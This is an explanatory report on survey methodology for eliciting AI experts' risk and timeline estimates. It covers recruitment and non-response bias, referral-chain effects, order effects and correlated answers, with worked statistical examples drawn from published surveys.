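# Order effects and recruitment bias when AI experts are asked about risk one after another

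## How are AI experts asked for probabilities, and what can make one answer depend on another?

Expert elicitation means asking specialists for probabilities or dates by a set procedure. Researchers use it when an event has never happened, or has happened too rarely for anyone to count frequencies. Examples are a catastrophe caused by artificial intelligence (AI) and the arrival of AI that can do all human work. Regulators have begun to ask for risk estimates. The Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act calls on developers of the most advanced models to estimate systemic risk by "state of the art" methods. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Code does not define those methods and that there is no consensus on what they are.

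Experts differ widely on the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, often called "P(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites the researchers Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, and Yann LeCun, who puts it at effectively zero. With a spread that wide, a survey's overall estimate depends heavily on which experts answer. It may also depend on what they knew of one another's views. An expert may join a study because a colleague suggested her, or may see a chart of earlier answers before giving her own.

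A private estimate is the answer an expert gives before learning what others in the study said. An expert can still give one after seeing estimates from outside the study. For example, many respondents to later AI surveys may have seen the figure reported in *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (CBS News, September 2026).

### What experts estimate, and in what form

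Risk surveys define the bad outcome differently. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Catastrophe is usually less severe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), it meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than 100 billion US dollars of financial loss, within five years. Each of their experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, instead of giving a single percentage. A 10% answer in one survey is therefore not comparable with a 10% answer in the other.

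Questions about timelines need a definition of human-level AI. Grace and colleagues used "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They told respondents to think about feasibility, not adoption. Half of the respondents were given fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supplied the years, while the other half were given fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supplied the probabilities. The 50% point lay 17 years ahead with fixed probabilities and 34 years ahead with fixed years, although a person with one settled belief should give consistent answers to both versions. Because respondents were assigned to a version at random, the form of the question is the likely cause of the difference.

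To combine the answers, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points and averaged the curves. The average curve passed 50% in 2047. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, call that date a median, which is easy to misread because the median of the averaged distribution need not equal the median of the dates the experts gave.

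### Means, medians and odds

Suppose ten experts put the risk of extinction at 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 5, 8, 10, 60 and 80%. The median, the middle of the ranked answers, is 5%. The mean is 17.5%, and the two highest answers account for four-fifths of it. If the two experts who gave them decline the invitation, the mean falls to 4.4% but the median only to 4%. Real answers are skewed in a similar way. On the extinction question quoted above, Grace and colleagues found a mean of 16.2% and a median of 5%.

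A decision maker who trusts every expert equally, and cannot tell which of them is right, has good reason to use the mean, because the high answers might be correct. The median gives the middle expert's answer and does not show how worried the most worried experts are. But if a study reports only a mean, its result can depend heavily on whether a few particular people were recruited.

Dates are skewed too. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) let respondents choose any year from 2012 to 5000, or "never". The median year for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2040, and the mean was 2081. Nobody could choose a year in the past, so outliers could only pull the mean later. An answer of "never" can be ranked after every year, but it has no numerical value to average.

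Percentage points are a poor measure of changes in small probabilities. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 50% to 51% are both one point, but the first doubles the expected number of deaths and the second raises it by a fiftieth. Odds show this difference better. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, p/(1−p), so 50% is odds of 1, 10% is 1 to 9 and 1% is 1 to 99. Going from 1% to 2% roughly doubles the odds, while going from 50% to 51% multiplies them by 1.04. When p is small, the odds almost equal p, so a ratio of odds is nearly a ratio of probabilities.

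Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, ln(p/(1−p)). Equal ratios of odds become equal distances on this scale. For example, 0.1% is about as far from 1% as 50% is from 91%, because both moves multiply the odds by about ten. Researchers can also average answers on this scale, which can change the result. If two experts answer 1% and 50%, the ordinary mean is 25.5%, but averaging their log-odds and converting back gives about 9%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite log-odds, so an analyst must first replace it with another number, and the replacement can also change the result.

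The scale also affects whether anyone notices an influence on the answers. If something in the procedure doubled the eight lower answers in the example and left the 60% and 80% answers unchanged, the median would double from 5% to 10%, but the mean would rise only from 17.5% to 21%.

### Chains, referrals and summaries

Three practices can connect the experts in a study with one another. One is a chain of interviews, in which a researcher talks to experts one after another and brings something from earlier interviews into later ones, such as a sharper question, an objection the last person raised, or perhaps a number. The tenth expert then answers in different circumstances from the first.

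A panel built by referral grows as participants name or invite others. The researchers choose the first participants, called seeds, and each link from one participant to the next is a step in a referral chain. The usual alternative is to draw at random from a sampling frame, a list of eligible people, such as everyone who published at certain conferences in a given year. Researchers use referral when no good list exists or when strangers ignore their invitations. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, invited 182 people and interviewed 25, ten of them recruited through professional networks and recommendations. They asked initial participants to name people who had thought deeply about the subject or who might disagree with them.

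That request works against homophily, the tendency of people to know and name others like themselves, in this case people with similar views on AI risk. Referral also favours well-connected experts, because someone whom many colleagues know has more chances of being named. An expert's degree is the number of eligible people they know and could refer. Respondent-driven sampling is a form of referral that records who recruited whom and weights the answers to correct for differences in degree.

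An interim summary is a digest of earlier answers or arguments that participants see before they answer or revise. Delphi studies, in which a panel answers anonymously in rounds, rely on these summaries. A study can combine them with recruitment by nomination. Saeri et al., for example, recruited some of their experts through colleagues' nominations and showed the panel histograms and written reasons between rounds.

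### The wrong people, changed answers and correlated answers

Recruitment bias is a gap between the sample's views and the expert population's views that arises from how people came to be in the sample. It can occur even when respondents don't influence one another. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from Grace and colleagues' survey of AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers. Self-selection probably explains much of the gap, though the organisers also changed the wording slightly, offered ranges instead of asking for a number, and asked more than two years later. The audience was not recruited by referral, but a referral chain that starts among worried experts could produce the same kind of bias.

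An order effect is a change in an answer caused by what a researcher asked or showed beforehand, or by the respondent's place in the sequence. One form is anchoring, in which a person's estimate shifts toward a number they have just seen. Another is an information cascade, in which successive people follow earlier choices and ignore their own evidence. Suppose an expert who would have said 3% hears that a respected colleague said 20%, and answers 8%. Even if the sample is perfectly representative, its average can then be too high as a measure of private estimates.

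Correlated answers are a separate problem because they can make the average look more certain than it is, even when the average is accurate. Two members of the same laboratory have read the same papers and argued with each other about them, so the second person's answer adds some information to a survey, but less than an outsider's would. Clemen (1987), in *Combining Overlapping Information*, analysed the case in which experts' opinions depend on one another because they share information, without copying each other's answers.

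### What forty correlated answers are worth

Suppose that n experts give answers with the same variance, s², and that every pair of answers has the same correlation, r. A correlation of 0 means that the answers vary independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they move in lockstep. The variance of the mean is then

(s²/n) × (1 + (n−1)r).

If m independent experts had answered, it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective sample size:

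m = n / (1 + (n−1)r).

With 40 experts and a correlation of 0.1, the denominator is 1 + 39 × 0.1 = 4.9, and 40/4.9 is about 8. Statisticians call the 4.9 a design effect when it comes from the way a sample was drawn. A design effect is the variance of an estimate divided by the variance that a simple random sample of the same size would give. Answers to the extinction question in Grace and colleagues' survey had a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. Forty independent answers with that spread would give a mean with a standard error of 3.6 points. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard error is 8 points, so a researcher who used the usual formula for independent answers would report less than half the true uncertainty.

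More interviews help very little once the panel is moderately large. As n grows, m approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Experts in the panel | r = 0.02 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 40 | 22.5 | 8.2 | 3.1 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 44.5 | 9.8 | 3.3 |
| Ceiling (1/r) | 50 | 10 | 3.3 |

In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) used a fuller model of experts' errors and reached the same general conclusion, that a set of dependent sources is worth as much as a smaller number of independent ones. They also found that the value of each additional source can fall very rapidly.

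The formula applies to AI experts as it does to anyone else, but the correlation between their answers is uncertain. The 0.1 used here is only an illustration, and real panels will not have one value for every pair, since colleagues agree more closely than strangers do. The formula also does not correct for bias, so if the average answer is wrong, a larger effective sample only makes it look more certain.

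### The average opinion or the best forecast

Whether any of this counts as distortion depends on the study's goal. That goal might be to measure the average private estimate in a defined expert population, such as all authors at the main AI conferences in a given year, or to produce the most accurate forecast that experts can jointly make. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft Expert Judgment Data Base*, draw a related distinction between a census, which surveys the distribution of views across an expert community, and two kinds of consensus, political and rational. They also hold that agreement among experts cannot be the goal of a structured method, because experts come to agree through the scientific method itself, which an elicitation cannot replace.

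Discussion between experts can make their answers less representative of expert opinion but more accurate as forecasts. Suppose a panel is estimating when AI will be able to run a laboratory experiment unaided, and one member knows of an unpublished result. If she describes it, the others may all move to an earlier date. Their new answers are probably better predictions, but they no longer show what the wider expert population believes, because that population has not heard about the result. If she is merely confident and mistaken, the discussion makes the answers both less representative and less accurate.

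Whom to recruit also depends on whether the goal is a census or a forecast. A census needs people who represent the population, including those who have given the question little thought. A forecaster may prefer the best-informed people, and asking experts whom they would consult is a sensible way to find them, provided that reputation reflects skill at the question asked.

The correlation in the formula also changes with the target. If 40 experts are drawn at random from a complete list and each answers alone, they count as 40 for a census, even if the whole field has read the same papers, because shared beliefs are part of what the census measures. For a forecast, any mistake in those papers can affect all 40 answers and does not average out, so the same people may count as only eight.

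The two targets also differ in how well researchers can check them. To learn whether contact moved the average private estimate, researchers can put the same question to a randomly chosen group that has had no contact and compare the answers. They have no such test for accuracy about extinction, because extinction has not occurred and one outcome would not refute an estimate of 5%. Sarma and colleagues note that experts have no track record on predicting human-level AI in particular. Anyone who argues that discussion made an AI panel's risk estimate more accurate must therefore rely on evidence from other questions, whose answers are known.

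## How much do AI risk numbers depend on who is asked?

Published estimates of severe AI risk differ by a factor of ten or more between groups of respondents. Recruitment, question wording, survey date and the definition of harm each explain part of the spread, and two surveys usually differ in several of these at once. To isolate the effect of recruitment, a researcher needs groups that answered the same question at about the same time, which only a few AI surveys provide.

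### Who answered the main surveys

Grace and colleagues compiled a list of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. They found email addresses for 92% of them and wrote to every address in October 2023. Of these addresses, 18,459 worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, ran it again in 2024, but the results were not yet available when Grace (2025) answered common criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025.

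In 2019, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors from two of the same conferences to take a survey, and 524 (20%) took part.

A team at University College London (UCL) heard from more people, but its response rate was lower, at 4%. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, over 4,000 researchers in more than 90 countries answered the team's open question about what worried them most. AI Impacts, which runs the rival survey and so is not neutral, also objects that the team chose its survey population without a transparent rule and apparently excluded a fifth of the completed surveys.

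*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* used a smaller and more mixed list. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 replies, about 10%. Most of the people emailed were authors at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. Field added around 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge. Those fellows made up most of the safety researchers in the sample.

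Two other projects compared experts with superforecasters, people with an unusually accurate record on shorter-range questions. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, 88 superforecasters debated with specialists in AI, nuclear, biological and general existential risk. The organisers, Karger and colleagues, reported that 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members see AI as a leading threat to humanity. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions a standing panel in waves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the eighth wave opened on 20 April 2026. The ninth ran from 19 May to 10 June.

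In the table, HLMI is the high-level machine intelligence of Grace and colleagues' timeline questions.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Authors at six AI venues | 15% | October 2023 | Chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, assuming HLMI exists | Median 5%; 38% gave at least 10% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Authors at two AI conferences | 20% | 2019 | Same outcome categories | Median 2% |
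| UCL | Researchers in over 90 countries | 4% | Published 2025 | "What worries you most about AI?" | About 3% named existential risk |
| Field | Authors, students, contacts, safety fellows | 10% | Published 2025 | Whether technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% agreed |
| Persuasion tournament | Specialists and superforecasters | Panel | 2022 | Chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 | Median 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |
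| LEAP, wave 8 | Experts, superforecasters, the public | Panel | April–May 2026 | Year when AI completes eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | Median 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters, 2037 for the public |

### Different people, same question

The tournament allows the cleanest comparison because AI experts and superforecasters answered the same question in the same year. The odds implied by the experts' median were about eight times those implied by the superforecasters'. Both medians are imprecise because the groups were small. Grace and colleagues quote 95% confidence intervals of 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median and 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters', which overlap.

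A gap between experts and superforecasters could exist without recruitment bias, because they are different populations and may reason differently. But the meetup figures give a reason to suspect that the experts who took part were unlike other experts. Suppose, as an extreme case, that every expert who had been to a meetup gave a higher risk than every expert who had not. The non-attenders, 58% of the experts, would then have given the lowest 58% of the answers, and the median expert's answer would be higher than about 86% of theirs (50/58). Under the same assumption, the median superforecaster's answer would be higher than about 55% of the answers from superforecasters who had not been to a meetup (50/91), which is close to the typical non-attender's answer.

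It is unclear how close the tournament came to that extreme, because the 42% covers all the experts together, including the nuclear and biological specialists, who gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI. Conference authors, whom nobody recruited through effective altruism, gave a median of 5%, more than the tournament's AI experts did, which also fits poorly with this explanation. But the conference authors were asked broader questions. One had no deadline, and others counted permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. This could have raised their estimates enough to hide a recruitment effect in the tournament.

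Surveys with similar designs can produce different medians even when they recruit from the same group. Zhang and colleagues, like AI Impacts, surveyed researchers who had published at the same conferences and used the same outcome categories, but their median for an extremely bad outcome was 2% instead of 5%. A trend over time probably does not explain the difference, because AI Impacts found 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a median can jump from 2% to 5% when a small share of respondents change their answers. That jump multiplies the odds by 2.6, and a gap of similar size between two other surveys is therefore weak evidence of recruitment bias.

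The gap is larger between the authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues and the forecasters described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* Three-quarters of the forecasters gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes such as human extinction, while 38% of the authors gave at least 10%. The true gap is wider, because the 38% includes authors who answered exactly 10%. Epoch AI describes the forecasters as roughly junior AI professionals with views that are fairly common in the AI safety community. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The forecasters answered later than the authors, and the two questions may not have matched word for word, but neither difference seems large enough to explain why the forecasters' share is about twice as high.

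Respondents to Field's survey rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57. Safety researchers were about 9% of the sample, and the overall mean was 3.13, slightly on the side of agreement. If they had been half of the sample, with academics and industry staff in the same ratio to each other, the same question would have produced a mean of about 2.45, on the side of disagreement. There were at most ten safety researchers, most of them from one fellowship, so their average is a rough guide to safety researchers in general.

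Superforecasters do not always give the more cautious answer. In LEAP's eighth wave, they expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks two years earlier than the experts did. The measure of task length, from the AI testing organisation METR, stood at 1.5 hours when the wave opened. Experts expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, superforecasters 3.5 and the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that in the ninth wave the median expert and the median superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same through 2040. The groups nearly agreed on the 2026 question, where they had a recent measurement to start from and the outcome was months away. They differed more on a date several years off, and the tournament's groups differed most on extinction. An analyst therefore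 could not use the gap between groups on software tasks to correct an expert panel's extinction estimate.

### Different questions

The UCL and AI Impacts surveys appear to conflict the most. About 3% of the UCL respondents named existential risk as their main worry, while 38% of the AI Impacts respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome. But these answers are compatible, since a researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

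Data from Grace and colleagues suggest that many researchers think this way. They asked how much concern eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% calling for substantial or extreme concern. Ranked by the share who chose "extreme", a catastrophe caused by a powerful AI system whose goals were set wrongly came seventh. Yet the same pool of respondents gave a median probability of 5% or 10% for extinction, depending on the question. Differences between the questions could therefore explain most of the gap between the two surveys, and the two headline figures can't show how much comes from recruitment. The UCL team presents the answers as evidence of how researchers see risk and doesn't claim that they predict anything.

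The same problem appears in Field's survey, where 77% of the 111 respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A journalist could describe the group as worried or as sceptical and quote an accurate figure for either description.

Event definitions and deadlines can also shift estimates in opposite directions. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of national security practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe with at least 10 million deaths by 2050. Among AI authors surveyed in 2023, 58% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Ten million deaths is a far smaller harm than extinction, so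 if the practitioners thought like the authors, a larger share of them should have given at least 5%, though the 2050 deadline could have lowered that share.

But the question put to the authors set no deadline, and Grace and colleagues told them to assume that HLMI would exist. The authors' combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047, so an author who gave 5% assuming HLMI exists would give at most about 2.5% for a catastrophe that HLMI causes by 2047. That adjustment alone would move many authors below 5%. With so many differences in the questions, the comparison cannot show which profession is more worried.

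The same figure can also mean different things to different groups. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) says that inside an AI lab a 10% estimate can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, but most people would not board a plane with that chance of disaster.

### Different dates

Expert views on AI can change quickly. AI Impacts asked conference authors the same HLMI question in the summer of 2022 and in October 2023, and the forecast year for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The second survey covered four more venues, but respondents from the original two conferences answered much as the rest did, so the wider recruitment did not cause the shift. The mean probability of an extremely bad outcome also fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%, while the median stayed at 5%. Two surveys a year apart can therefore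 differ by thirteen years or ten percentage points even with the same method.

News can also arrive during a survey. On 8 May 2026, toward the end of LEAP's eighth wave, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model to the benchmark the panel was forecasting. Anyone who answered after that date could have known something that earlier respondents did not.

Several prominent people in the field gave public warnings in September 2026, and many AI researchers will have read them. These researchers' later risk estimates may differ from what they would have said in August. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who had just joined the company's board, wrote that he expects humanity to permanently lose control of any superintelligence it builds without better alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)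 quoted Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who considered a genuine loss of control "entirely possible" unless people act.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on 7 November that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, only 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may have shifted between 2023 and 2026, but the 2023 question offered five speeds and asked about optimism, not policy, and the two samples may differ. The publication date also does not show whether the respondents to the new survey answered before or after the September warnings. If they answered after, part of the majority could also be a short-lived reaction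 to the news.

A standing panel can measure such a shift better because the same people answer each time. Both LEAP waves ended before September, so they provide a baseline. If the Forecasting Research Institute repeated the questions after the warnings, new recruitment could not explain a change in the median, although members dropping out could.

### What a 15% response rate allows

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey hold different views from those who were invited but did not answer. It is a form of recruitment bias and can affect even a survey with a perfect sampling frame.

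Suppose 15% of the people invited reply, and 40% of those who reply give at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That group is 0.15 × 0.40 = 6% of everyone invited. Anywhere from none to all of the 85% who do not reply might share this view, so the share among everyone invited lies between 6% and 91%.

If a fraction r of the people invited respond, and a share p of the respondents give a particular answer, the share among everyone invited is between rp and rp + (1 − r). These bounds are 1 − r apart, which is 85 percentage points here, regardless of what the respondents say or how many people are invited. For the UCL survey, which had a 4% response rate, the bounds are about 0.1% and 96%. A median has no useful bounds when fewer than half of the people reply, because the others could all have answered 0% or all have answered 100%.

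The extremes are not credible. The share giving a risk of 10% or more could be as low as 6% only if none of the roughly 15,700 authors who did not reply would have done so, yet 40% of those who replied did. A narrower range requires an assumption about the people who did not reply. The strongest is that they would have answered as the respondents did, which gives 40%. A weaker one is that their share differs from the respondents' by at most 10 points, which puts the overall figure between 31.5% and 48.5%. If the difference could be as large as 20 points, the range is 23% to 57%.

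It may be easier to judge how much more likely one group was to respond than the other. If people who see a risk of at least 10% are k times as likely to respond as everyone else, the odds of that view among respondents are k times the odds among all those invited. If 40% of respondents hold that view, the share among all those invited depends on k as follows.

| Response rate of high-risk researchers, relative to the others | Share among all invited |
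|---|---|
| Half | 57% |
| Equal | 40% |
| Twice | 25% |
| Three times | 18% |
| Six times | 10% |

The share of people who rated the risk as high was 38% among the conference authors surveyed by Grace and colleagues and 75% among Epoch AI's forecasters. If both groups came from the same population and self-selection explained the whole difference, people who rated the risk as high would have been about five times as likely as others to take part in the forecasting survey. That is an upper estimate of the selection, since the forecasters were not a sample of conference authors. For the true share among conference authors to be only 10%, opinion would have had to affect participation even more strongly in Grace and colleagues' survey, whose organisers took steps to prevent this.

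### How AI Impacts tried to limit non-response bias

The organisers' invitation described the survey as about "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, so that people could not easily decide whether to take part based on their views about extinction. The organisers sent an announcement in advance and at least four reminders, and they paid $50, or donated the same amount to charity, for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. They first tested the payment by offering it to one pilot group of 5% of the addresses and withholding it from another. The group offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the organisers offered it to everyone.

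Payment and reminders raise the response rate, which narrows the bounds a little. They may also change who replies. Someone with no interest in AI risk has little reason to give up 15 minutes but may do it for $50, and each such reply makes participation depend less on interest.

The concealment was incomplete because the invitation carried some of the organisers' names and affiliations and linked to earlier surveys, which had received wide publicity. AI Impacts thinks AI safety researchers probably take part at a higher rate, and a handful of people wrote to check that colleagues interested in safety had been invited. But AI Impacts argues against a large effect on the results because the survey's median for extremely bad outcomes was the same in 2016, when few people could have recognised the survey and the response rate was somewhat higher.

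The concealment also allows narrower bounds for one group, the people who opened the survey. In 2023, 3,270 people opened it, and 492 of them left without answering anything. If all 492 had held low estimates, a share of 40% among the respondents would be 34% among everyone who opened the survey. If all had held high estimates, it would be 49%. Of the respondents, 95% finished. The questions themselves therefore cannot have driven away enough people to change the results much. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the roughly 15,000 people who never opened the survey and could judge it only by the invitation or what they already knew of the project.

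Some of those people refused because of their opinions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer" perspective. AI Impacts cites a tiny informal poll suggesting that such people could make up about 10% of non-respondents, but doubts that they are so common. If that figure were right, if all the refusers put the risk below 10%, and if the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share who put it at 10% or more would fall from 40% to about 37%. The median for extinction would stay at 5% even if every refuser had answered zero, because the answer now at about the 45th percentile is also 5%. But the poll is too small to rule out that 40% of non-respondents were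 refusers of this kind, which would lower the share to 26%.

### What separates respondents from non-respondents

Grace and colleagues looked up public information on random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average invitee, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

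The under-represented groups mostly gave similar answers to other participants, which limits the effect of these differences. Academics and industry staff both had a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Among all participants, 58% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome, compared with 59% of those with over 1,000 citations, 56% of those with over 10,000, and 48% of those who had spent at least twenty years in their field. Women expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they were only about a tenth of the population. Researchers who had studied in Asia gave a higher median for extinction, 10%, and replied less often, so correcting for region would raise the overall estimate.

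Public records show a person's employer and citations but not their opinion of AI risk, so this comparison can't show whether worried researchers were more likely to respond. But people in industry were noticeably less likely to respond, even though nothing in the invitation discouraged them, and it would not be surprising if opinion had an effect of similar size. A response rate twice as high among worried researchers is therefore a serious possibility. In that case, a 40% share among respondents would correspond to 25% among everyone invited.

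A second check is to group respondents by how much they had thought about the subject. Only 10.3% said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans, a category that should include nearly everyone who works on AI safety. If 40% of all respondents gave at least a 10% risk, and that 40% included everyone in this category, excluding the category would lower the share to 33%. AI Impacts also looked separately at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little". Their median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole sample. The median was 9% among those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal".

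This is good evidence that enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the 5% median, but it is weaker evidence about refusals. Someone like Dietterich has considered the argument and rejects the framing. If many such people declined to take part, the answers of colleagues who have thought little about AI would not reveal it.

All of these checks require a list of the people invited. When a panel grows by referral, its organisers can work out bounds only for the experts whom somebody named.

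## What happens to a sample when experts name other experts?

In a referral panel, bias can begin with the choice of seeds, the first experts recruited. Researchers usually pick people they know or have read, and someone who studies catastrophic risk is likely to know others who take it seriously. Experts also tend to name people similar to themselves (homophily), so later recruits are likely to share the seeds' views. Well-connected experts are more likely to be named, but this adds to the bias only if their views differ from those of other experts.

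### A model with two groups

Suppose that one third of experts are concerned and privately put the risk at 20%, while the other two thirds are less concerned and privately put it at 2%. The true mean is then 8%. Every expert is connected to the same number of other experts. Concerned experts name another concerned expert 80% of the time, and less concerned experts name another less concerned expert 90% of the time. Each participant names one person, who always accepts.

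If c is the probability that one participant is concerned, the probability for the next participant is 0.8c + 0.1(1 − c), which equals 0.1 + 0.7c. A value of 1/3 reproduces itself, and any gap between c and 1/3 shrinks by 30% at each step. With a concerned seed, c starts at 1, so the gap starts at 2/3. After k steps the expected concerned share is

1/3 + (2/3)(0.7^k).

The expected answers of the first six people are 20%, 16.4%, 13.9%, 12.1%, 10.9% and 10.0%. They average 13.9%, nearly double the true odds. A researcher who plotted the answers in interview order would see the estimates fall by half, even though no expert had heard another's answer. A trend along a referral chain is therefore not enough to show that earlier answers influenced later ones.

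Longer chains reduce the bias slowly, because the early answers stay in the average.

| People in the chain | Expected average, concerned seed | Expected average, less concerned seed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 16.8% | 3.6% |
| 6 | 13.9% | 5.1% |
| 12 | 11.3% | 6.4% |
| 25 | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| 50 | 8.8% | 7.6% |

These are averages over many possible chains, and a single chain can be much further off. About a third of six-person chains from a concerned seed (0.8^5) include only concerned experts, so their average estimate is 20%. From a less concerned seed, 59% of chains include only less concerned experts and average 2%.

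Taking the median does not correct this bias. In a large panel of many such six-person chains, each starting from a concerned seed, about 66% of participants would be concerned, so the median estimate would be 20%, compared with 2% in the population.

A bigger panel helps only if the chains get longer. If each participant names two people, a panel of 15 is complete after three steps and has an expected average of 13.7%, compared with 10.7% for a single chain of 15. Adding any number of six-person chains from concerned seeds leaves the expected average at 13.9%.

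Mixing the seeds reduces the bias much faster. With one concerned and one less concerned seed, two chains of six average 9.5%, which removes three quarters of the bias. With one concerned seed for every two others, the expected average is exactly 8% at any chain length. But to choose that ratio, the researchers would need to know already that a third of experts are concerned, which is much of what the survey is meant to find out.

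Neither remedy corrects for differences in degree, the number of colleagues each expert knows. Suppose concerned experts know twice as many colleagues as the others, perhaps because they go to more workshops on the subject, and both groups name people from their own group 80% of the time. In the long run, half of the participants will be concerned, wherever the chain starts, and the average will settle at 11%. Respondent-driven sampling is designed to correct this error.

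### Refusals and early stopping

Refusals bias a chain sample more than a survey of a fixed list, because an expert who refuses also names nobody. Suppose concerned experts are twice as likely to accept an invitation, and researchers respond to each refusal by asking the same participant for another name. If both groups' naming habits stay as in the original model, 89% of concerned participants' successful referrals would be to other concerned experts, up from 80%. For less concerned participants, the share would rise from 10% to 18%. In a long chain, 62% of participants would be concerned and the average risk estimate would be 13.2%. Inviting people at random from a complete list, with the same difference in acceptance, would give 50% and 11%.

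Interviewers often stop when they hear nothing new, a point they call saturation. Mohammadi, König and Zimmermann (2025), in *Multi-layered sampling strategy for qualitative interviews*, describe it as the usual guide for referral samples when the aim of expert interviews is to generate theory. Saturation is a reasonable way to judge whether the interviewer has heard the main arguments, but a poor way to judge how common each view is, because homophily makes answers repeat early. In the model, if the seed is concerned, a researcher who stops after three matching answers has a 64% chance of stopping at the third interview, and will then report 20%. If the two people after the seed were drawn at random, the chance that both were concerned would be 11%.

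### Whom experts name in practice

The naming rates in the model are assumptions, but for AI, co-authorship offers a rough check on them. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics from twelve conferences and sorted the authors by the keywords in their papers. They found that 83.1% of co-author links joined authors in the same category, compared with the 87% of referrals that stay within a group in the model.

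The comparison is loose because safety and ethics researchers differ in what they study, which is related to how likely they think a catastrophe is but not the same. People can also name colleagues they have never written a paper with, especially if an interviewer asks for someone who disagrees. If concerned experts named other concerned experts only 60% of the time, and the remaining experts named each other 80% of the time, the six-person chain from a concerned seed would average 11.3% instead of 13.9%.

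Better evidence on naming comes from outside AI. Keller, Dornschneider-Elkink and Tung (2025), in *China Watchers*, began with 43 seeds and asked each expert on Chinese politics to name at least 10 to 20 others. By March 2024 the list had 2,200 names. Experts based in the United States made up 30% of the list, but 78% of the people they named were also based there.

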